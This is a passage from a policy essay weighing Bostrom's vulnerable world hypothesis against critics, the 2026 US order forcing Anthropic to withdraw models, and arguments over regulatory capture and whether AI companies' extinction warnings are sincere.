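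The hypothesis also doesn't specify who should be in charge. Bostrom notes that it is consistent with one dominant superpower imposing the remedy on everybody else, and that the remedy need not be fully legitimate. So even someone who accepts the whole argument needs a separate argument for giving the power to any particular government, company or group of experts.

### Doubts about the danger and the cure

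In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable. He had never seen data showing that small groups could do more and more damage with germs, bombs or computers, although people in technology often told him they could. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a black ball must be close because attacks keep getting worse. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns a sudden discovery. If easy nukes had been possible, a graph of past attacks would have looked ordinary until someone discovered how to make them. Hanson was also writing before AI could find and exploit serious software flaws. This ability has made hackers more dangerous, but nothing they have done comes close to Bostrom's threshold.

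Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad law. Unlikely disasters that call for more government are hard to weigh against unlikely disasters that call for less, and someone who looks for only one kind will get a lopsided view. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new drawbacks of strong governance as carefully as he looked for new benefits. This criticism is fair, because the example above depends entirely on the risk of tyranny, which Bostrom does not try to estimate.

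Strong governance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant part of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so seems to justify still more surveillance.

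A character in a novel is weak evidence that repression creates willing destroyers, and the effect would have to be large to defeat Bostrom's argument. On the scale of one to 100,000, doubling the number of willing destroyers raises the chance of devastation by about 6 percentage points. If policing stops 99 per cent of them, repression would have to create a hundred times as many to cancel the benefit. But this calculation holds only if the police catch everyone equally well. In the novel, the astrophysicist works at a secret military base and uses its equipment to contact the aliens. A surveillance state would employ many people in positions like hers, and they would know how to avoid surveillance.

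Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can see which lines of work lead towards danger and avoid them. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. But a good map would also help terrorists, so somebody would have to decide who could read it.

Another objection is that open societies find dangers sooner, because people can criticise officials and publish bad news. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely, yet the danger came from the state's own illegal weapons programme, and secrecy protected the people responsible. A world government that behaved similarly would have no foreign scientists or journalists to expose it.

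Democracies make mistakes in secret too. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed would not contribute added to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside experts might have caught the error.

Bostrom could reply that open societies also spread dangerous knowledge faster. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, partly because its writer thought secrecy shielded the people who made such weapons from criticism. No disaster followed, since hydrogen bombs are very hard to build, but an article about nuclear weapons that were easy to build would have been far more dangerous. Openness helps most with dangers people can fix once they know about them.

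### Peter Thiel's warning about fear

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, sees a world state as the greater danger. He makes the case in religious terms. In an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, he discussed two novels from the early twentieth century in which the Antichrist takes over the world, and noted that neither properly explains how. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the answer, which is that the Antichrist would come to power by talking about Armageddon all the time. Without the theology, the argument runs:

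1. People would not accept a world state that could police everyone unless they feared something worse.
2. Nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI give them something worse to fear.
3. A world state would have no rival to check it, and nobody could move away from it.
4. Therefore, a world tyranny would most likely win consent by promising to prevent catastrophe.

The third premise is the strongest. People can leave a badly governed country, and other countries can offer them a better example, but a world state would remove both possibilities. Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end for good.

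The first two premises fit the twentieth century less well. Thiel cites *One World or None*, a short 1946 film that presented world government as the only alternative to destruction. Fear of the bomb was intense that year, yet governments could not agree even on an international agency for atomic energy. Fear has concentrated power much more effectively within countries. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, Hitler's government used fear of a communist uprising to suspend civil liberties throughout Germany. Scholars of international relations call such appeals to a threat securitisation.

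The conclusion is plausible, but it shows only that somebody could abuse fear. A tyrant might warn of catastrophe, but so would an honest person who saw one coming. Suppose that one public figure in a hundred wants to rule the world and always warns of disaster, and that half of the others warn of it too. Someone who gives a warning then has about a 2 per cent chance of being a would-be tyrant, compared with 1 per cent for public figures in general. That justifies slightly more suspicion, but the warnings may still be right.

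Thiel goes further and says people should worry more about the world state than about catastrophe, because nobody worries about it. Neglect is a good reason to give a problem more attention, but it doesn't make the problem more likely. The worry isn't so rare either, since George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has been famous for over seventy years. Thiel also says Bostrom's remedy includes forcing people to hold less diverse views, but Bostrom thinks changing what people want would give only very partial protection.

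In the same interview, Thiel grants that new technologies are dangerous but argues that a society without growth would be more dangerous, because people would fight over shares of a fixed amount of wealth and politics would become more autocratic. That is a reason not to stop technology in general. It is a much weaker reason to oppose rules for a few kinds of biological research or the largest AI models, since those rules would leave most sources of growth alone.

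Thiel has since applied the argument to particular people. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay in which he and Sam Wolfe cast climate activists and AI safety researchers as the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires". In lectures in Nashville that autumn, he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to boost their popularity, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026). The essay assumes that treaties and shared rules lead towards a world tyranny, but most have not. Countries have cooperated for decades on aviation safety and the ozone layer without merging into one state.

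Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist looks much like the people who want to regulate his businesses, and that nobody can debate AI rules in good faith with someone who thinks supporters of those rules serve the Antichrist. Thiel's interests don't make his argument false, but his suspicion should apply to him too. Fear of tyranny can also lead people to seek power, as it did when OpenAI's founders set out to build powerful AI before Demis Hassabis could.

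### What governments do with emergency powers

Thiel's argument would be stronger if governments regularly abused the powers they gain in emergencies, and there is some evidence that they do. About nine in ten constitutions have provisions for emergencies. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, although one would expect stronger powers to save lives by letting governments act faster. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

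These results are correlations, and countries that give their leaders generous emergency powers may be worse governed in other ways. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones or autocracies, so a strong executive isn't always harmful. Even so, the study undermines the assumption that concentrating power in an emergency at least makes people safer.

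Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. Some countries were probably in trouble before they declared an emergency, and some leaders may have declared one because they had already decided to weaken their opponents.

In a 2021 article for BBC Future, Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of societies, described how states respond to threats by centralising power and clamping down, with Covid-19 as a recent example. He calls this the "stomp reflex". Leaders often expect the public to panic, although disaster researchers mostly find that people stay calm and help one another. Kemp's account is broader and more interpretive than the statistical studies, and is useful here mainly as a warning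 that governments tend to tighten control whether or not the danger requires it.

Governments differ widely in whether they later give the powers back. Most of those that declared emergencies over Covid-19 ended them within a few years. Egypt kept a state of emergency in force from 1981 to 2012. France declared one after the Paris attacks of 2015 and ended it two years later, but only after parliament had written several of the powers into ordinary law, so those powers outlasted the emergency.

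All these emergencies had a recognisable end, such as a flood going down, but the kind Bostrom describes might not. He says that if nobody can invent a defence against a black ball, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and the authority that protects it could never safely stand down. The record of ordinary emergencies is therefore probably too encouraging a guide to whether a central authority over AI would give up its powers.

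### Szilard and the bomb

The real Szilard did much of what Bostrom's imaginary one does. He tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions, and in 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. After further prompting from the British, the American government set up the Manhattan Project to build one first.

Only a government could pay for such a project, and paying for it gave the government the power to decide how to use the result. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, distrusted Szilard so much that in 1942 he drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien, which the Secretary of War refused to approve. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany had no bomb, but almost all the scientists kept working, even after Germany surrendered.

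In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the terms of surrender public and Japan had rejected them. Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Bostrom writes that many of the scientists later campaigned for international control, but had little influence because they no longer controlled nuclear policy.

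In 1946 scientists helped defeat a bill that would have given the armed forces a large part in running atomic energy, and Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, helped write the report behind the American plan for international control. Under that plan, an international authority would own uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, and countries could do only the safer work themselves.

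Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

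Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but he quickly lost control of the response. This counts against the hope that people who see a danger first will lead the response to it. The episode also counts against the hope that a frightened world will accept a central authority, since it did not accept one even when only one country had the weapon and was offering to give it up.

Encouragingly, the world has kept nuclear weapons in few hands without a world government. Only nine states have them today, partly because of treaties and other efforts to stop their spread, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. This was much easier because bombs need rare materials and large factories, which inspectors can look for. The largest AI models also need a lot of specialised hardware, but anybody can copy a finished model.

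### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took over decisions about access to AI from Anthropic, a company that had warned of its dangers. The department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two months after the company held back Mythos Preview.

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI earlier that month, proposing a "voluntary framework" under which companies would let the government examine their most capable models before release. Lawfare reports that officials had invited technology executives to an earlier signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Some objected that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. Others feared that a voluntary review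 could become a licensing system. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

The final order stated that nothing in it authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the same section still provided for a government benchmark to measure when a model had become dangerous, which a compulsory system would also need.

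The Commerce Department used export-control law to ban foreign users, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July. Export-control law mainly covers goods and technical information, and it treats giving some kinds of information to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found this a strained fit. Users receive a model's answers, which do not exist until someone asks for them, and the department has said that potential access to information does not count as releasing it. The department could in theory have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden administration rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

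A defender of the government could say that it had no better tool and that waiting for Congress would have left a dangerous model on sale for months. This argument from lack of time is a reasonable defence of a short suspension if the danger was real. Outsiders, however, had no way to judge whether it was. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its finding that weaker models could spot the same flaws, but the government published nothing to contradict it.

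Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but called the way it had done so arbitrary. It also raised the suspicion that officials were less concerned about the model than about punishing Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration for almost a year over limits on military use of its AI. Nobody outside the government can rule that out. A fair procedure with published reasons would have protected both the officials and the company.

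Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the executive order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rule-making. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly says the administration's dealings with individual companies have shaped the industry without setting out clear rules. Companies can't easily comply with rules they haven't seen, and they have good reason to stay on friendly terms with whoever applies them.

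The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after less than three weeks, which is fast for an emergency measure. But it kept the wider power, and by then it was also vetting the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. RANE warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models, which would leave the government controlling a smaller share of the world's AI.

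By October Conner was calling the result a de facto licensing system, despite the wording of the order. Outsiders could not tell who had been allowed to read the secret framework or whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on access to American models for its safety tests, so a rule made in Washington to reduce the danger could prevent Britain from testing for it.

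## How warnings about AI shape regulation, and who gains from them

When a government sets aside its usual procedures because of a danger, somebody has normally persuaded it that survival is at stake. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how this happens in their 1998 theory of securitisation. A speaker, such as a minister or a scientist, claims that something threatens the survival of, for example, a nation or humanity. An audience with the power to act then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts, it allows a measure that ordinary politics would have ruled out.

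A warning has no effect unless its audience accepts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of American officials who present Europe's use of Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Their success depends on whether Europeans believe them or trust their own good experience with the products.

People who warn about AI's dangers can't count on choosing the measure that follows. In May 2023 leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". That October President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, that made companies report safety tests of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. But in June 2026 his officials accepted that an Anthropic model was dangerous and forced the company to withdraw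 it. Anthropic had done more than most companies to warn of such dangers.

The same alarm can also lead to very different rules. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official documents on AI from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding 15-word window, and scored each pair on a scale where 0 means the terms appear together only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they never appear apart.

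In the EU texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52, and the most influential terms concerned certification. In the American texts, the closest term was "robustness", at 0.38, and the most influential terms named fields such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability", at 0.24, and the most influential terms concerned labelling AI-generated content. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as part of the social order.

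Some of this evidence is weak. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, the number a single mention would produce if the window moves one word at a time. The European result is stronger, with "health" appearing in 975 windows, though the EU's AI Act often repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". Even so, officials in all three places talk about safety but give power to different people. European rules create work for certifiers, while Chinese rules give officials more say over what models produce.

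### Stories about AI and the policies they favour

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) studies three narratives about AI risk through a close reading of one text from each camp. The text representing the fear of extinction is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The text for the opposite view is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks regulation holds back progress. The third is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harms such as surveillance and discrimination.

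Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR, looking at the future each describes, who is expected to win and lose, how technology is portrayed, and how much people can still change. MIRI's story favours experts and strong international control, including a global "off switch" for the most advanced AI. Andreessen's favours entrepreneurs and markets. DAIR's favours the communities that AI affects, which DAIR says should be able to refuse a system altogether. They find that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes, which leaves little room for trying a policy and changing it if it fails.

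This supports the idea that a description of a danger favours some policies over others. It doesn't show that governments adopt those policies because of the story, and the paper doesn't settle how such stories reach policymakers. One text per camp is a small sample, and none of the three comes from a company that trains frontier models. The story that most favours central control comes from people who would stop those companies from building superintelligence. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, has a much clearer financial interest in his story.

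Some critics think talk of extinction helps AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm they already do. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

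One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about the threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment it made them slightly more worried. Every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

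In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

The study is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of harm at once. But it measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, while part of the critics' complaint is about the attention of officials, journalists and funders. At a two-day summit, a session on extinction leaves less time to discuss discrimination in hiring, even if the delegates are worried about both.

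### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation because it can protect them from competition. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let any new company start a major route network since 1938. He explained that a few firms gain a lot from such a rule, while millions of customers each lose a little. If a rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and the money goes to four companies, each company gains $50 million a year. The companies will hire lobbyists to get that rule, but few customers will spend time opposing it to save $2.

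Stigler's theory did not explain how such a rule wins public support. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle suggested an answer, using American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. A politician could please both groups while talking only about the Baptists' reasons.

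The two groups don't need to plot together, and the Baptists may be sincere and right. Yandle's theory is most useful for predicting what form a rule will take. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal power stations to clean their smoke with expensive equipment, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to stop power stations from switching to low-sulphur coal. Congress could have limited pollution and let power stations choose how to comply, but that would have done less for those producers.

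Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in 2023, casting people who fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from start-ups as the bootleggers. Unlike the people in Yandle's story, the head of an AI company can belong to both groups.

Most people who accuse AI companies of capture have Stigler's version in mind, but researchers now use the term more broadly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence. By this definition, a weak rule or no rule at all can be a sign of capture, but persuading a government to adopt a good policy is not capture. The definition is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what the public interest is, and the 17 policy specialists interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

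### The charge against the AI companies

The usual accusation has three premises:

1. The companies' warnings lead governments to adopt costly rules.
2. Those rules burden smaller rivals more than they burden the companies.
3. The companies give the warnings for that reason.

The first two premises are about effects and the third is about motives. A company could warn for selfish reasons and fail to get the rule it wants, or warn sincerely and end up with a rule that ruins its competitors.

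Warnings about AI helped produce Biden's executive order on AI and some state laws, but governments have often rejected or weakened the rules that followed. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024, and in 2026 Trump weakened his order on advanced AI after technology leaders objected.

The second premise depends on how lawmakers design a rule. If complying costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.05 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million pays half. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, reserves its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety plan, for companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Start-ups don't have these duties, so the law does little to protect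 large companies from them.

| Rule | Who would bear most of the cost | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports from very large developers only | The largest AI companies | Smaller rivals |
| A licence for every powerful model | Newcomers, who must pay before they earn anything | Companies that already have lawyers and safety staff |
| A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models | Developers and users of open models | Companies that sell access to closed models |
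| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Chipmakers and Chinese developers | American developers |
| A limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow | Companies trying to catch up | Whoever leads when the limit takes effect |
| A federal law that cancels stricter state laws | People whom the state laws protect | All large developers |

An exemption for smaller companies can stop protecting them as computing gets cheaper. Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10^26 calculations to decide which models counted as large. If the cost of computing halves every two years, reaching that threshold will cost an eighth as much after six years, and a rule meant for the largest companies will begin to apply to much smaller ones.

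Critics also disagree about what the companies are trying to get. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposed remedies "relatively toothless". If so, the remedies would not shut out many competitors. But a company could still gain from proposing a mild rule if doing so prevented a harsher one. That would be a different kind of capture from the one Andreessen meant.

### What the companies have lobbied for

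Lobbying records are limited evidence of what companies want from AI regulation. American lobbyists must report how much clients pay them and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. In 2025 Meta spent roughly $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject, not only AI safety. A company's public letters, endorsements and political donations are better evidence of its position.

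Anthropic fits the charge most closely, because it has repeatedly asked for rules. In the summer of 2025, Amodei opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Anthropic endorsed California's law that September. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards, and by that autumn it was promoting its own bill in Congress.

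California's law applies to Anthropic, and so would many of the state laws that the ten-year ban would have blocked. The company's support for such laws is therefore weak evidence of a plan to burden smaller rivals. Anthropic already published safety plans, though, so complying with California's law took less new work for it than for a large competitor that didn't. Its campaign for tighter limits on selling chips to China fits Yandle's account better. Anthropic defends the limits on grounds of national security, but they would also hold back some of its strongest competitors. The security argument may still be right, but Anthropic's stake in it is a good reason to hear it from people who don't compete with Chinese developers.

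OpenAI has moved away from supporting licensing. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. According to *Time*, OpenAI was already urging European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws, and in May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If the company's warnings in 2023 were a ploy to get a licensing system, it dropped that goal once the government became willing to leave it alone.

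Much of the industry's political money has gone towards weaker rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light regulation, and the first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. Meta set up its own funds. In July 2025 Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

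Smaller companies have lobbied against rules too. The French start-up Mistral fought parts of the AI Act with the help of Cédric O, a former French minister. In July 2025, Mistral joined larger European firms in asking the EU to delay the law by two years. Smaller companies would be expected to object if the law burdened them most, but Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, also wanted weaker rules.

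The specialists Wei and colleagues interviewed at the start of 2024 were already more worried about weak rules than strict ones. They included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that the industry would bring about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

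Most of those interviewed did not think the industry had captured American AI policy at that point, though many disliked how much influence it had. In 15 of the 17 interviews, specialists mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider. Their examples included the claims that regulation would make America lose its race with China and that governments must choose between safety and innovation. One specialist described something closer to Stigler's theory, in which a large company asks for a law that requires what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. The interviews took place before the main state laws and the federal restrictions of 2026, so they reflect an earlier stage of the dispute.

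Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) had similar findings in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 ways companies can influence regulation, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and ignoring existing laws. They found 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles, most of them published between late 2023 and early 2025. About half the articles also contained a narrative that companies or officials used to justify their actions. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 and then appeals to the national interest.

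All three are mainly arguments against regulation. None of the 11 recurring narratives the researchers found was about the danger of extinction. The closest to a warning was the appeal to the national interest, which included fears of falling behind in an "AI race". Securitisation can work in either direction, because people can use fear of a foreign rival to block safety rules just as others use fear of AI to demand them.

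The exact numbers are uncertain. The researchers took 25 of the 100 articles from a collection they had chosen partly for being about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those, but in only 3 per cent of the other 75, which came from Reuters and were chosen more systematically. The two people who read each article initially agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and had no label in common on 35, so they settled the final labels by discussion. Birhane and colleagues also say that the study does not measure how much capture takes place or whether these methods changed any policy. It does show that reporters were covering much pressure to weaken rules at a time when the best-known accusation was that companies wanted stricter ones.

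### Whether the warnings are a plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defended the sincerity of AI companies that warn of extinction. He considered three claims about their motives: that they want to make their products sound powerful, distract people from present harms, or get rules that shut out competitors. He called all three clearly false and gave three reasons.

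He first points out that experts without a company to promote are worried too, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

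The survey is one of a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15 per cent of those invited that year replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. Researchers who study AI are also not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society. These limitations don't support the idea that the companies invented the fear, which would require hundreds of academics to have made it up or fallen for it.

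More recent evidence suggests the worry has grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a safety non-profit, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term.

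Some of Alexander's other witnesses gave up or risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of shares by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. He wrote in his resignation thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone it down in public. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, is a weaker example of independence than Alexander suggests, because he had worked for Google for a decade before he left in 2023 to speak freely. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

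A critic could reply that academics aren't independent either, since the industry pays for much of their research. Birhane and colleagues describe company grants, joint appointments and sponsored conferences. But this influence wouldn't necessarily make academics more afraid of AI. One specialist told Wei and colleagues that some companies promote engineers who say anyone who really understood AI would not fear it.

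Alexander's second reason is that the people now warning about AI did so before they had companies to protect. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

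If Hedley remembers this correctly, people at the same company gave very different weight to safety and profit, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the companies" are sincere. The evidence that Amodei himself is sincere is strong, because his 2026 call for developers to slow down together closely resembles what he wanted nine years earlier, when he had no company of his own.

Alexander's last reason is that such a plot would be very foolish. The events of 2026 give this some support. Anthropic's warnings helped convince officials that its models were dangerous, and it then had to withdraw two of them. A company that only wanted to impress customers could have called its models brilliant without saying they might kill everyone. But people sometimes carry out foolish plans, and a warning can benefit a company despite the risks. Being known for caution may help Anthropic recruit researchers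 and win customers who handle sensitive data.

Together these arguments make it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger for profit. They do much less to explain why a company supports one remedy over another. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 can still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the rule that suits his business, much as the prospect of money swayed two of OpenAI's founders in 2017.

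### Why a bad motive does not refute a warning

Even if Alexander is wrong and a company warns of disaster purely for profit, the warning could still be true. In the 1970s scientists worked out that chemicals called CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, resisted regulation for years and then supported international limits in 1986. Many historians think it did so partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. DuPont's profits had no bearing on whether CFCs were destroying ozone, which scientists established by measuring the atmosphere.

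The motive of whoever gives a warning affects how much it should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new AI model is dangerous. Suppose also that an independent tester would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 per cent if it were safe. An alarm from the tester then raises the probability of danger to 67 per cent. If the company that makes the model would give a warning 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 60 per cent if it were safe, because warnings bring publicity, its warning raises the probability only to 27 per cent.

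If the company would give the same warning whatever it found, the warning isn't evidence either way, and the probability of danger stays at 20 per cent. The warning would lower that probability only if the company were more likely to warn about safe models than dangerous ones. So proof that a company is lying about its reasons is a reason to ignore its warning and look at other evidence, such as the results of outside tests. The same applies to an investor who profits from saying that AI is safe.

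### What good motives leave open

The motive behind a warning doesn't show whether the warning is true or whether the resulting policy is wise. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and putting it in fewer hands. This could be true even if everyone who is afraid is sincere, so Alexander's essay doesn't rebut it.

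Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar point in reply to a different essay by Alexander. Alexander had defended a plan in which responsible companies build very powerful AI before anyone else, then use their lead to make it safe before releasing it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) compared this plan with a technology entrepreneur's openly domineering call for America to win. He found Alexander's version much wiser in tone, but wrote that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing", since both have the supposed good side race ahead. This slightly overstates the similarity, because a company that spent its lead on safety would behave differently from one that spent it on domination. But outsiders would see the same race in either case until the lead was secure.

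The evidence on the effects of these warnings is mixed. California's law has made large developers more open by requiring them to publish safety plans, but the federal government's secret framework has made it harder to know who decides which models people may use. So far the US executive branch has gained most clearly from the warnings, since it now controls access to the most capable models without a new law from Congress. Companies have kept building models but have less freedom to decide when and to whom they release them.

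People who want stricter rules also have reason to worry about capture. A 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, summarised by Longterm Wiki, argues that AI safety regulation is especially easy for powerful companies to exploit. In a comment on the essay *AI regulation is unsafe*, Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation had not thought much about how capture might make catastrophe more likely. This could happen if a regulator relied on the leading companies to write its safety tests, since they would choose tests their own models could pass. Even Anthropic, by Hubinger's account, has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A law that made the leading companies' current methods the official standard could keep out competitors with better ideas and leave the danger in place.

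## Concentrated control as a danger in itself

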